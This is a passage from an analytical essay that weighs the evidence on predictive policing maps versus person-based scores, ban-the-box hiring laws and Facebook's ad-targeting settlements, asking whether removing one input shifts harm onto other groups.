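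PredPol knew about the likely imbalance. One of its founders led the 2018 study that added a fairness penalty to the algorithm. The study estimated that, without the penalty, Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the penalty because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

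The argument from victims' reports does not apply to every prediction. PredPol told police forces not to forecast drug offences or other offences that depend on officers' discretion, but some did anyway. In Piscataway, the software made nearly 9,600 drug crime predictions.

### From a box to an arrest

The Markup's matching can show that the software recommended more patrols near one group's homes than near another's, but not whom police stopped or whether an officer came at all. It also can't show that the forecasts were wrong, because the reporters had no way to check whether the predicted crimes took place.

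The reporters sent more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies to find out what police did, and 11 supplied arrest data. In those places, arrests in the predicted areas were about as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one. The data supported neither PredPol's claim that its boxes would deter crime and so reduce arrests, nor critics' expectation of more police contact. However, the reporters could not tell which arrests came from a patrol and which from a resident's call.

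In all 11 jurisdictions, the areas with the most predictions had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times the city's average. Individual predictions had no visible effect on arrests, so the software was most likely flagging streets where police already made many arrests, though the figures cannot rule out a slow feedback loop.

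One reason the software had no effect is that officers often ignored it. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed responses to less than 2% of predictions, though the force may not have logged every response. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the predictions to individual officers. Piscataway's police chief called the software "a useless tool", and 11 of the 13 forces that answered the reporters' questions had stopped using it.

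If officers did mostly ignore the boxes, allowing or banning PredPol would have made little difference to residents. We can't assume the same of a system that officers follow closely.

Person-based systems can leave clearer records of whom police target. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office listed people it expected to commit crimes, and the Tampa Bay Times found that deputies checked on them more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten people on the list were minors. Reporters could count the visits because each one had a named target. When police replace a list of people with a map of places, they may also stop producing the records that would show whether they still focus on the same people.

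### Crime maps in the United Kingdom

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reports that nearly all of the 33 UK police forces in its count had used tools that score places, but only 11 had used tools that score people. A rule covering only personal scores would therefore not have affected the many forces that had used only place-based tools.

Amnesty's argument that the systems discriminate starts with records shaped by the over-policing of poor and racialised communities. Computer Weekly reported Amnesty's conclusion that forces were "supercharging racism". The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents the forces' leaders, replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. It defended hotspot patrols as a deterrent but accepted that stop and search can do harm, particularly to Black people.

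Both sides base their arguments on real features of the system. Police in England and Wales search Black people at roughly four times the rate of white people, but that national ratio isn't enough to determine how much the maps contribute to the difference.

Amnesty has since called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). British ministers, by contrast, promised in August 2025 to create a real-time crime map of England and Wales by 2030, with an initial £4 million for prototypes. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders", according to the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*.

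Those inputs blur the difference between scoring places and scoring people. If a street's score rises because a known offender moves in, the map reveals something about that resident even though it names only the street. The smaller the area, the easier it is to guess who the resident is. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, published by UKRI, the public body that funds the research, promises a "fine-grained level of detail" for crimes including theft, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls. In the announcement of the map, Tracey Burley, chief executive of the charity St Giles, warned that some communities risked unfair profiling.

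Police already have a simpler map for knife crime, a Home Office tool that marks hotspots to within 0.1 square kilometres, an area a little over four times the size of a PredPol box. In April 2026, the UK government announced more than £26 million for the 27 forces that cover 90% of knife crime. The same week, the Home Office's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026) set out a plan to halve such crime within a decade. The hotspots will get more patrols, CCTV, knife-detecting arches and live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

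When police use a hotspot map to decide where to put facial recognition cameras, a decision about a place turns back into a check on persons. The cameras scan everyone on the street, including people whom no system has ever scored. If the hotspots are mainly in minority neighbourhoods, residents there will be scanned more often than people elsewhere, even if the software is equally accurate for every face.

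More money for crime mapping is coming. *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) announced five research challenges on safer streets, which cover concentrations of crime among other subjects. In Parliament, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, covers how police forces use AI and what safeguards and governance they need. Its questions do not mention crime maps, but the one on proportionate use is broad enough to include them. The committee will take written evidence until 3 February 2027.

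### Los Angeles: a list, its zones and a separate map

A city that stopped using a list of people and then relied more on maps could provide direct evidence that harm had moved. Los Angeles looks promising because its police used both kinds of system and ended both.

Operation LASER gave people points for arrests and police contacts. It also marked zones where gun violence had been frequent, and officers gave these extra attention. PredPol was a separate product that the department had used since the early 2010s, mainly to forecast burglary and car crime. The department ended LASER in April 2019, after the Police Commission's inspector general criticised how inconsistently officers had selected people for the lists. It dropped PredPol a year later, and the chief, Michel Moore, cited the pandemic's effect on the budget.

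A programme called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing followed. Police still used crime data to identify areas for attention but promised to work more with residents. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, regarded it as the old approach under a new name.

This order of events does not fit a simple story in which maps replaced personal scores. PredPol was running before LASER ended, and it forecast different crimes. LASER's own zones ended with its lists. No law had forbidden the personal scores while allowing the maps, so the department had no legal reason to switch from one to the other. LASER's successor could have continued the work of the earlier zones, but similar patrols in the same streets would not be enough to show that a burden had moved there from the list, because some of those patrols were there before.

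For people on LASER's lists, the change removed one formal reason for officers to seek them out. Officers who knew them could still have stopped them. Since July 2018, California has required the Los Angeles police to record the perceived race of everyone they stop, but the state's stop data contain no names. A researcher could use the data to track stops of a racial group, but not stops of the people who had been on the lists.

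Even the comparison by group would be difficult. The stop data cover only nine months before LASER ended, and PredPol's end coincided with the first months of the pandemic, when far fewer people were on the streets. Ending PredPol may also have changed little on its own. The Markup reported that the inspector general found officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations, though they stayed at some for more than an hour.

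### Chicago: from the heat list to the microphones

What happened in Chicago looks more like a move from persons to places. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) recounts it as background to a set of interviews. The police began using the Strategic Subject List in 2012 to identify likely perpetrators and victims of violent crime. They ended it in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. The Chicago Sun-Times had reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

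In 2018 the police started using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects possible gunfire and gives officers a location. It reacts to sounds rather than forecasting crime, but like a crime map, it sends police to a place without naming a suspect. Officers responding to an alert expect to find someone with a gun, so they may treat whoever is there as dangerous. In March 2021, police responding to an alert killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

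Ziosi and Pruss report that investigations found ShotSpotter was inaccurate and increased unconstitutional stops and over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. This is evidence that a place-based system added to the burden on the group that had dominated the top of the list. The city ended the contract in September 2024.

But the evidence doesn't show that the burden moved. Police didn't adopt ShotSpotter to replace the list, because it arrived a year before the list ended. Chicago had also used CompStat, a programme that mapped crime to direct police, since 2003, nine years before the list began. Some residents could have faced all three systems at once, and for them the end of the list may have been a partial relief.

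To apply the before-and-after test, a researcher would need to know how often police stopped the people on the list before and after 2019, and what reason officers gave for each stop. The published history of the two systems is consistent with the harm having either decreased or moved.

In 2024 London's police scrapped the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which also scores individuals. Police who lose one system for scoring individuals may build another, at least where the law still allows it.

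### Using a forecast to examine the police

Rotaru, Huang and colleagues (2022) later used place-level data from Chicago for a different purpose. In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities*, they built a model that forecasts crime from the dates and locations of past incidents, and also used it to examine how police respond when crime rises in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

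Rotaru and colleagues' model divides the city into small areas and learns how events in one tend to precede events in others. They modelled violent and property crime, and separately modelled the number of arrests. This let them compare changes in crime with changes in arrests, and check whether the relation depended on a neighbourhood's wealth.

According to Ziosi and Pruss's summary of the results from Rotaru and colleagues, when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests there rose too. In poorer neighbourhoods, arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. Rotaru and colleagues concluded that police had limited resources and prioritised wealthier areas when demand increased. They suggested allocating patrols by need instead.

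This is compatible with The Markup's finding that arrests were highest in heavily targeted areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose police make 100 arrests a month in a poor district and 20 in a rich one. Crime then rises by the same amount in both, and monthly arrests change to 95 in the poor district and 25 in the rich one. The poor district still has far more arrests, but police responded to the extra crime only in the rich one, so residents of the poor district can be stopped too often and still not get enough help.

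Arrests depend partly on the kind of crime, whether witnesses come forward and how quickly victims report. These can differ between rich and poor neighbourhoods, so unequal priorities are not the only possible explanation. Rotaru and colleagues warned that incident logs contain biases from unequal reporting and surveillance, which no statistical control can reliably remove. The analysis compares neighbourhoods by wealth, so it is weaker evidence about race.

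Despite those doubts, the study tested the police's response across the whole city using public records without anyone's name, which would be hard to do with a list of personal scores. A rule that banned all place-level crime models would also ban this use, unless it made an exception for research and oversight.

What people should do about the result is more contested. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, most of them in the Chicago area: seven from community organisations, six researchers and five from the public sector. They included police officers, one of the tool's developers and people with direct experience of the criminal justice system. The participants used the evidence of bias to support very different proposals:

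- Some wanted to reform patrol allocation, much as the developers had suggested.
- Some wanted to reject policing by algorithm altogether.
- Some took the bias as a reason to treat crime as a product of social conditions and to invest in repairing families and communities.
- Some wanted to turn the data on people in authority.
- Some of the more powerful participants used it to reaffirm existing police practice.

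The disagreement is partly about what the bias is. If the bias is that poor neighbourhoods get too little police response, the remedy is to send more officers there. Participants with experience of the criminal justice system tended to see the source of the bias as systemic, and extra patrols would not remove that source. Ziosi and Pruss favour giving these participants' knowledge more weight.

The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people, many of whom they found through referrals from earlier participants. Only eight of the 18 interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, which no police department had deployed.

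## Field experiments: what happens when police follow the predictions

Unlike records of deployed systems, an experiment can show what police would have done without the predictions, provided that chance or an unrelated event determines which predictions officers receive. The best evidence of this kind comes from studies in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and a large American jurisdiction that the researcher agreed not to name. None of the three studies replaced a list of names with a map, so none directly measures whether such a switch moves harm elsewhere. But two of them counted arrests by race, so they provide the closest available evidence of what officers do after a map sends them to a street.

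### Los Angeles: two maps of the same streets

In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately mapped 20 boxes per shift as predicted locations for burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw then determined which map officers received. The two maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers had instructions to "get in the box" when they had time, and chose their own tactics there. The trial covered 510 days.

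Both maps scored places, and the Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from the previous week's crimes. The trial therefore compared one place-based method with another, and it included no days when officers patrolled without a map.

A side test in Kent, England, is more relevant to regulation by person or place because it compared an analyst who studied known offenders with an algorithm that used only crime reports. The analyst spent three or four hours a day on this work and placed boxes largely according to where offenders and their associates lived, worked and spent time. Such a map names nobody, but patrols that followed it would have ended up outside particular people's homes. Police did not act on either map in this test, so the researchers could check both against the crimes that followed. The algorithm captured 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and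 4.0% for the analyst. At least for choosing where to patrol, a force that gave up its files on individuals might lose little accuracy.

In Los Angeles, crime across a division was lower on days when officers spent more time in the algorithm's boxes. At the average patrol time, Mohler and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

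The experiment does not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. The algorithm's estimate was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, but the gap between them is well within the range of chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a significant difference between the two. Two of the original researchers later accepted that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

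Another weakness of the 7.4% figure is that the researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they weren't answering calls, so they would have had more time to go on quiet days. This could explain some of the link between patrol time and low crime, even if the patrols prevented nothing. In the simplest comparison, the Foothill division used each map on 62 days and had 346 of the targeted crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of a few per cent.

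George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who helped run the trial, co-founded PredPol. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

The two founders and a colleague later used the trial to look at race. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analysts' days. They scaled up the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood, where it had fewer days. The table adds up their figures for the three divisions.

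| Arrests | Analysts' days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole divisions:** Black | 2,245 | 2,164 |
| Latino | 2,470 | 2,447 |
| White | 755 | 714 |
| **Inside that day's boxes:** Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

Each group's share of arrests was about the same under both maps, and Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. But the number of arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled with the algorithm's map, and arrests of Black people there rose by 100. Across the divisions, arrests of Black people fell slightly, so there is no sign that the algorithm's map increased the burden on Black people as a whole.

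The doubling may not mean that patrols caused more arrests. The algorithm chose busier places, where police may have made more arrests on any day. The trial produced the data to check this, because the algorithm drew its boxes even on days when officers received the analyst's map. Comparing arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers did and didn't receive them would have isolated the effect of the patrols, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It does report that arrests per recorded crime were no higher in the algorithm's boxes. This is some reassurance, but not much for offences such as drug possession, where an arrest usually adds a recorded crime.

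The lack of a racial difference between the maps doesn't show that either one was fair. If officers arrested Black residents at twice the rate that their behaviour justified, whichever map they carried, the trial would find no difference even though both maps led to discriminatory arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased.

The trial could also have missed a real difference between the maps. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, which could be chance or a modest shift. Arrests are only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, so these data would not show whether officers had stopped and searched many more people without arresting them. Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely, because more stops would normally produce more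 arrests.

### Philadelphia: patrols compared with ordinary policing

In Philadelphia, some districts had no predictions at all. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. A program called HunchLab picked three boxes, the same size as PredPol's, in each district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers had no financial stake in it. The groups differed in what police did with the boxes:

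- **Awareness:** officers heard about the boxes at roll-call and went there when they could.
- **Marked car:** officers also heard about the boxes, and a marked police car had the job of patrolling them.
- **Unmarked car:** the same, but with an unmarked car and often with officers in plain clothes.
- **Control:** police had no access to the predictions and worked as usual.

The researchers studied property crime for three months in the summer of 2015, then randomly reassigned the districts and studied violent crime for another three months.

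Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes than the control districts, which had ordinary policing, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The other two approaches made no clear difference to property crime. Violent crime was somewhat higher under all three approaches than in the control districts, but those differences could easily be due to chance too.

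The experiment had little statistical power because crime in any one small area is rare. The predicted areas in the five control districts had 68 property crimes over the property phase, even counting the squares next to each box, and 24 violent crimes over the violent phase. Patrols in similar areas would therefore have had few crimes to prevent. According to the R Street Institute, a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, also found no meaningful drop in property crime.

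Ratcliffe and colleagues counted the neighbouring squares because of what they saw while riding along on 101 patrol shifts. A car couldn't realistically stay inside a box the size of a city block, partly because many of the streets were one-way, so officers kept driving through the streets around it. People on a street the software had not selected could therefore see almost as much of the police as people in the box, and a calculation based only on the boxes would miss part of the burden.

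The experiment measured crime but not who was stopped or arrested, so it can't show whether the patrols fell more heavily on one group. HunchLab's possible inputs included household income and the share of rented homes, two of the inputs that the SoundThinking method most often removed because of their links with race. The only promising result came from cars that people could see, not from officers watching covertly for someone to catch. The results are too imprecise for this to be more than a hint, but if visibility deters crime, police may not need to stop many people to get the benefit.

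### Boxes that officers stopped receiving

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies an American jurisdiction of more than a million people where police used PredPol. It compares boxes that police received with similar boxes that they didn't, using a change in the software's settings rather than random assignment.

Until 20 November 2019, the daytime maps used reports of car break-ins, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and gunfire. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed some of the boxes. PredPol went on calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer received them unless the new map happened to include the same place. This created two sets of boxes chosen by the same formula:

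1. Before the change, officers received the boxes and had instructions to patrol them between calls.
2. After the change, the software still produced the boxes, but officers didn't receive them.

If the two sets are otherwise alike, any difference in crime or arrests comes from giving the boxes to officers. The official in charge told Jabri that the timing of the change was random, and officers saw the same "All Crimes" label throughout. But the first set dates mostly from summer and autumn, and the second from winter. The results therefore depend on how well Jabri adjusted for district, date, each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and any overlap with the new map.

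Delivering a box to officers reduced serious crime there (aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft) by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per shift. That is a fall of roughly 30% from the average of 9.3. The estimate is barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. A second method, which compared boxes just above and just below the software's cut-off, gave a larger reduction. But Jabri had to reconstruct the risk scores with a neural network that misclassified about 8% of boxes, so that result adds only limited support.

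Crime did not appear to move to neighboring areas. When Jabri added the eight surrounding boxes, the reduction grew to 4.8 crimes per 1,000. Offenders could still have gone further away or waited for a later shift.

The study also provides some field evidence on feedback loops. Calls about gunfire rose in delivered boxes, perhaps because officers were there to hear shots or because residents were more willing to call. Those calls fed later predictions and would have tended to bring police back, while the fall in serious crime would have had the opposite effect.

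### Two ways for an arrest gap to widen

Jabri then tested whether delivering a box changed arrests of Black and White people by different proportions. In the table, "significant" means that a result this large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect, and "suggestive" means between 5% and 10% of the time.

| Arrests for | White people | Black people | Difference between the two changes |
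|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime, in the box | Fewer (significant) | No clear change | Suggestive |
| Serious violent crime, with surrounding boxes | Fewer (significant) | No clear change | Significant |
| Serious property crime, in the box | Fewer (suggestive) | Fewer (suggestive) | None found |
| Traffic incidents, in the box | No clear change | More (suggestive) | Significant |

The estimates for Hispanic people were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

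The gap between arrests of Black and White people widened for both violent crime and traffic, but in different ways. For violent crime inside the box, Jabri's estimates imply that police would have made 0.99 arrests of Black people and 0.41 of White people per 1,000 boxes if officers had not received the boxes. When officers received them, the figures were 0.91 and 0.08. The gap grew from 0.58 to 0.83 because police arrested fewer White people, with no clear sign that they arrested more Black people.

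For traffic arrests, the gap appears to have widened because police arrested more Black people. Suppose police would have arrested 10 Black and 5 White drivers without the boxes, but arrest 14 and 5 with them. The gap grows from 5 to 9, and this time four more people are arrested.

The before-and-after test distinguishes these two patterns, but a measure of disparity does not. In the violent-crime pattern, Black people bear about the same burden as before and White people bear less. This may still be unfair, especially if officers let White suspects go, but it doesn't add to the burden on Black people. The traffic pattern does add to their burden, but the evidence for it is weaker because the increase in arrests of Black people is only suggestive, although the difference between the groups is significant.

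Jabri made four comparisons between Black and White arrests, and the more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. None of the four results would pass a common correction that divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The racial findings aren't conclusive, but they are a good reason to run the same analysis in other cities.

### Discretion inside the box

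A map made without data on race may still have widened a racial gap in arrests, because officers decide what to do once they arrive. Police in Jabri's study were told to patrol the boxes as they normally would. An officer who finds nobody breaking into a car may instead pull over a driver with a broken tail light, and has a lot of freedom in choosing which one. These choices determine *d*, the difference between neighbours in the earlier formula for stops.

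The discretion explanation is most convincing for traffic incidents, few of which would come to light without an officer present. Traffic incidents of all kinds rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, another suggestive result. Discretion is a weaker explanation for violent crime, which usually has a victim who can report it. Alternatively, White offenders might have been easier to deter.

There are other explanations for the traffic result too. Jabri had no data on who drove through the boxes, who broke traffic laws or whom officers stopped and released. The jurisdiction didn't track patrol cars, so the study can't show how long officers spent in a box. One would expect this pattern if officers used their discretion unequally, but it doesn't prove that they did.

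The Los Angeles trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared officers in the algorithm's boxes with officers in the analysts' boxes. If being told that a place is high-risk makes officers treat Black people more harshly, it should do so whoever drew the box, and the effect would cancel out between the two maps. Detecting it requires comparing delivered boxes with undelivered ones, as Jabri did.

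### Crimes prevented and people arrested

The reduction in crime also benefits residents of the targeted areas. In many American cities, the most-targeted areas have more Black and Latino residents than average, so those groups may receive a large share of the protection as well as a large share of the patrols. Jabri's data included the race of victims, but the paper doesn't estimate which groups the patrols protected.

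On Jabri's figures, 1,000 delivered boxes meant about three fewer serious crimes and perhaps one more traffic incident. Many residents would accept that exchange, but the household spared a burglary and the arrested driver are usually different people, and the driver may not live nearby. A court that accepted the fall in crime as a justification for the patrols might still ask whether police could achieve it while burdening people less.

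Police might be able to prevent burglaries without making the traffic arrests. Traffic offences played no part in drawing the boxes, and nothing in the study suggests that traffic arrests prevented burglaries. A police force could keep the patrols but tell officers not to make minor traffic stops in the boxes. Researchers could test this by applying the restriction to randomly chosen boxes, then comparing crime and the racial breakdown of stops in boxes with and without it.

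## Policy changes that removed one kind of information

Police in the field experiments received a map and kept all the information they already had. In contrast, laws have stopped many American employers from asking job applicants for one fact about themselves, and Facebook had to stop using postcodes and personal characteristics to choose who saw certain ads. In both cases, researchers could compare decisions about similar people with and without the missing information.

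### When employers have to guess

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, though employers can still ask later. The name comes from the box that applicants with a record had to tick. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records find work and reduce racial inequality, since Black men are disproportionately likely to have a record.

The main risk is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average for their group because a fact about the person is missing. An employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records but can no longer ask about them may guess from whether an applicant's name sounds Black, even if the employer does not dislike Black people.

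How much this hurts a group depends on how employers guess who has a record. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have records. While the box is on the form, employers call back 10% of applicants without a record and nobody with one. The table shows callbacks before the law, and after it under three assumptions about how employers guess.

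| What employers do | Group 1, no record | Group 1, with record | Group 1, total | Group 0, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about records | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Can't ask, and treat everyone alike | 56 | 24 | 80 | 80 |
| Can't ask, and use each group's true average | 49 | 21 | 70 | 90 |
| Can't ask, and believe half of group 1 have records | 35 | 15 | 50 | 90 |

If employers use the true averages, group 1 gets as many callbacks as before, but its members with records get more of them and its members without records get fewer. The burden shifted in the same way when a hypothetical police force replaced personal scores with district averages. In the last row, group 1 gets fewer callbacks overall because employers exaggerate the average.

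### Callbacks before and after the laws

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the two places adopted ban-the-box laws in 2015. Each applicant had a distinctly Black or distinctly white name, and some had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about records, so Agan and Starr could use them to account for other changes in hiring over the same months.

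Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record. White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban-the-box laws, and 43% more after the employers removed the question.

This doesn't show that Black applicants as a whole lost callbacks. The experiment compared Black and white applicants who were otherwise alike, but in real life more Black applicants have records, and the box was already reducing their callbacks. In the table, employers who switch to true averages give group 0 applicants without a record 29% more callbacks than equivalent applicants in group 1, although neither group's total has changed.

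The size of the increase suggests that employers were guessing badly. Suppose they called back applicants whose records they couldn't see at a rate between their earlier rates for applicants with and without records, depending on how likely they thought a record was. To raise the white advantage from 7% to 43%, they would have had to act as if at least 65% of the Black applicants had felony convictions, even if they assumed that none of the white applicants did. This calculation is rough, but it fits Agan and Starr's interpretation that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of how conviction rates differ by race.

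### The dispute over jobs

Studies that use fictitious applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, looked at employment instead, using differences in when states and cities adopted the laws. An earlier version of their study, *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that the laws reduced the chance of being employed by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) for young Black men with little education and by 2.3 points (2.9%) for similar Hispanic men.

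These estimates are less secure than the callback results. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. When Burton and Wasser corrected the errors, the estimate from one government survey, the Current Population Survey, changed little, but the estimated effect on employment in another, the American Community Survey, was no longer significant. The two results differed by more than chance would explain, so the estimated effect depends on which survey a researcher uses.

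Other economists who used the American Community Survey found that the laws helped Black men and hurt women, especially Black women, who are less likely than Black men to have convictions. They also found that employers began to ask for more education and experience once they couldn't ask about records. That would be another kind of substitution, one that would burden different people.

I think the callback and employment results can both be right. Callbacks measure how employers treat equally qualified applicants, while employment figures also include men with records who got interviews they would have missed if applications still had the box. Their gains could offset some or all of the losses to Black men without records.

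Noah Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that using such findings against the laws puts the blame in the wrong place, even if the social science is correct. Employers who reject people for having Black-sounding names are already breaking federal employment law. A government could therefore keep the box off the form and start checking callbacks by race. The laws in New Jersey and New York did not include such checks, and two academics did them using fictitious applicants.

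Bans on credit checks seem to have had a similar effect. When employers could no longer look up applicants' credit histories, job-finding rates for Black job-seekers fell by 7 to 16%, according to EconoFact, a site that summarises economic research. It also reports the reverse case, in which employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7 to 30% where employers could test for drugs. A clean credit report or drug test can protect a person from an employer's assumptions about their group, but a ban on credit checks might well help someone with bad debts.

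### From employers to algorithms

An algorithm can make the same substitution without holding any beliefs about race. Suppose a hiring model takes 20 points off an applicant's score for a criminal record and nothing for an address. In the two hypothetical districts used earlier, 30% of applicants from Riverside have records and 10% of those from Hillside do. A new law removes records from the data, and the company retrains the model to predict the same scores from addresses alone. The new effect of living in Riverside is:

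new effect = old effect + effect of a record × difference in record rates

That is 0 − 20 × (0.30 − 0.10) = −4. Removing individual records has made the score depend on place instead, so everyone from Riverside now loses four points compared with everyone from Hillside, including the 70% of Riverside's applicants who have no record.

The comparison with employers has limits. A model trained on good data would learn the true difference in record rates, so it should behave more like the employers in the third row of the table than those in the fourth. If its data came from uneven policing, it could exaggerate the difference as employers do. A model may also have hundreds of weak proxies, while an employer has a name and an address. The substitution happens only if someone retrains the model. Deleting the input from a finished model without changing anything else would not shift any weight onto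 addresses.

One advantage of studying an algorithm is that researchers can run the old and new versions on the same list of people and compare the results. Facebook made this possible in 2019.

### Facebook removes the inputs

Facebook used to let advertisers choose an audience from menus that included race, gender and religion. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, advertisers could also use a map to exclude everyone in a chosen area or ZIP code. A landlord could therefore avoid advertising to a minority by excluding either its members or the neighbourhoods where they lived.

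The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018. Facebook settled in March 2019 and removed age, gender and ZIP codes from the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers can still choose a location, but Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules require a US audience to include everyone within at least 15 miles of the chosen point.

The 15-mile rule regulates a place-based choice without banning it. A circle that large usually holds a more even mix of people than a ZIP code does, so the rule lowers the segregation ratio γ and limits the racial gap that an advertiser can create by choosing places. Unlike merging two police districts on paper, the rule also changes what happens to people, because location no longer excludes anyone in the larger area from seeing the ad.

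The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way and could still use people's online behaviour, but could not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or whom a user was "interested in".

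### What the new tool selected

In *Algorithms that “Don't See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether this made a difference. They built lists of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina. Some lists were all female or all male, and others were all Black or all white. From each list, they had Facebook create one audience with the old tool and one with the new.

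For gender, the researchers ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and used Facebook's figures on who saw it. Facebook didn't publish such figures for race, so they uploaded two much larger lists, of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters in North Carolina, and estimated how much of each list appeared in the new audiences.

| Original list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audience | Special Ad Audience |
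|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among people who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among people who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| All Black | Share of the large Black list included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| | Share of the large white list included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | Share of the large Black list included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| | Share of the large white list included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

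Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the gender makeup of the audience. People's online behaviour evidently carried nearly the same information. The results for race are similar, though less certain because the researchers didn't know the race of most people in the audiences. In the table, the new tool looks slightly more skewed by race than the old one, but it was slightly less skewed when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race.

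They also tried the tool as an employer might, by looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook staff email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. When they aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% of the people who received it were men, compared with 54% when they started from random Americans. An employer who chose the tool believing it couldn't discriminate would have been badly misled.

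As far as Sapiezynski and colleagues could tell, Facebook had removed the inputs it promised to remove in the settlement. In August 2019, while they were working on this, the US housing department proposed a rule that would have let companies accused of disparate impact defend themselves in much the same way, by pointing out that their model's inputs did not include close substitutes for protected attributes. Judging by the Facebook results, a company could remove the obvious substitutes and still produce nearly the same audience.

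The settlement hadn't addressed a second source of skew, Facebook's delivery system, which decides who in an advertiser's chosen audience sees an ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. Sapiezynski and colleagues aimed different job ads at the same audience, which had roughly equal numbers of men and women. They found that 72% of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who saw an ad even when advertisers couldn't target by gender, age or ZIP code.

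### The second settlement regulates the result

In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also had to build a system to reduce the disparities that its delivery algorithms caused.

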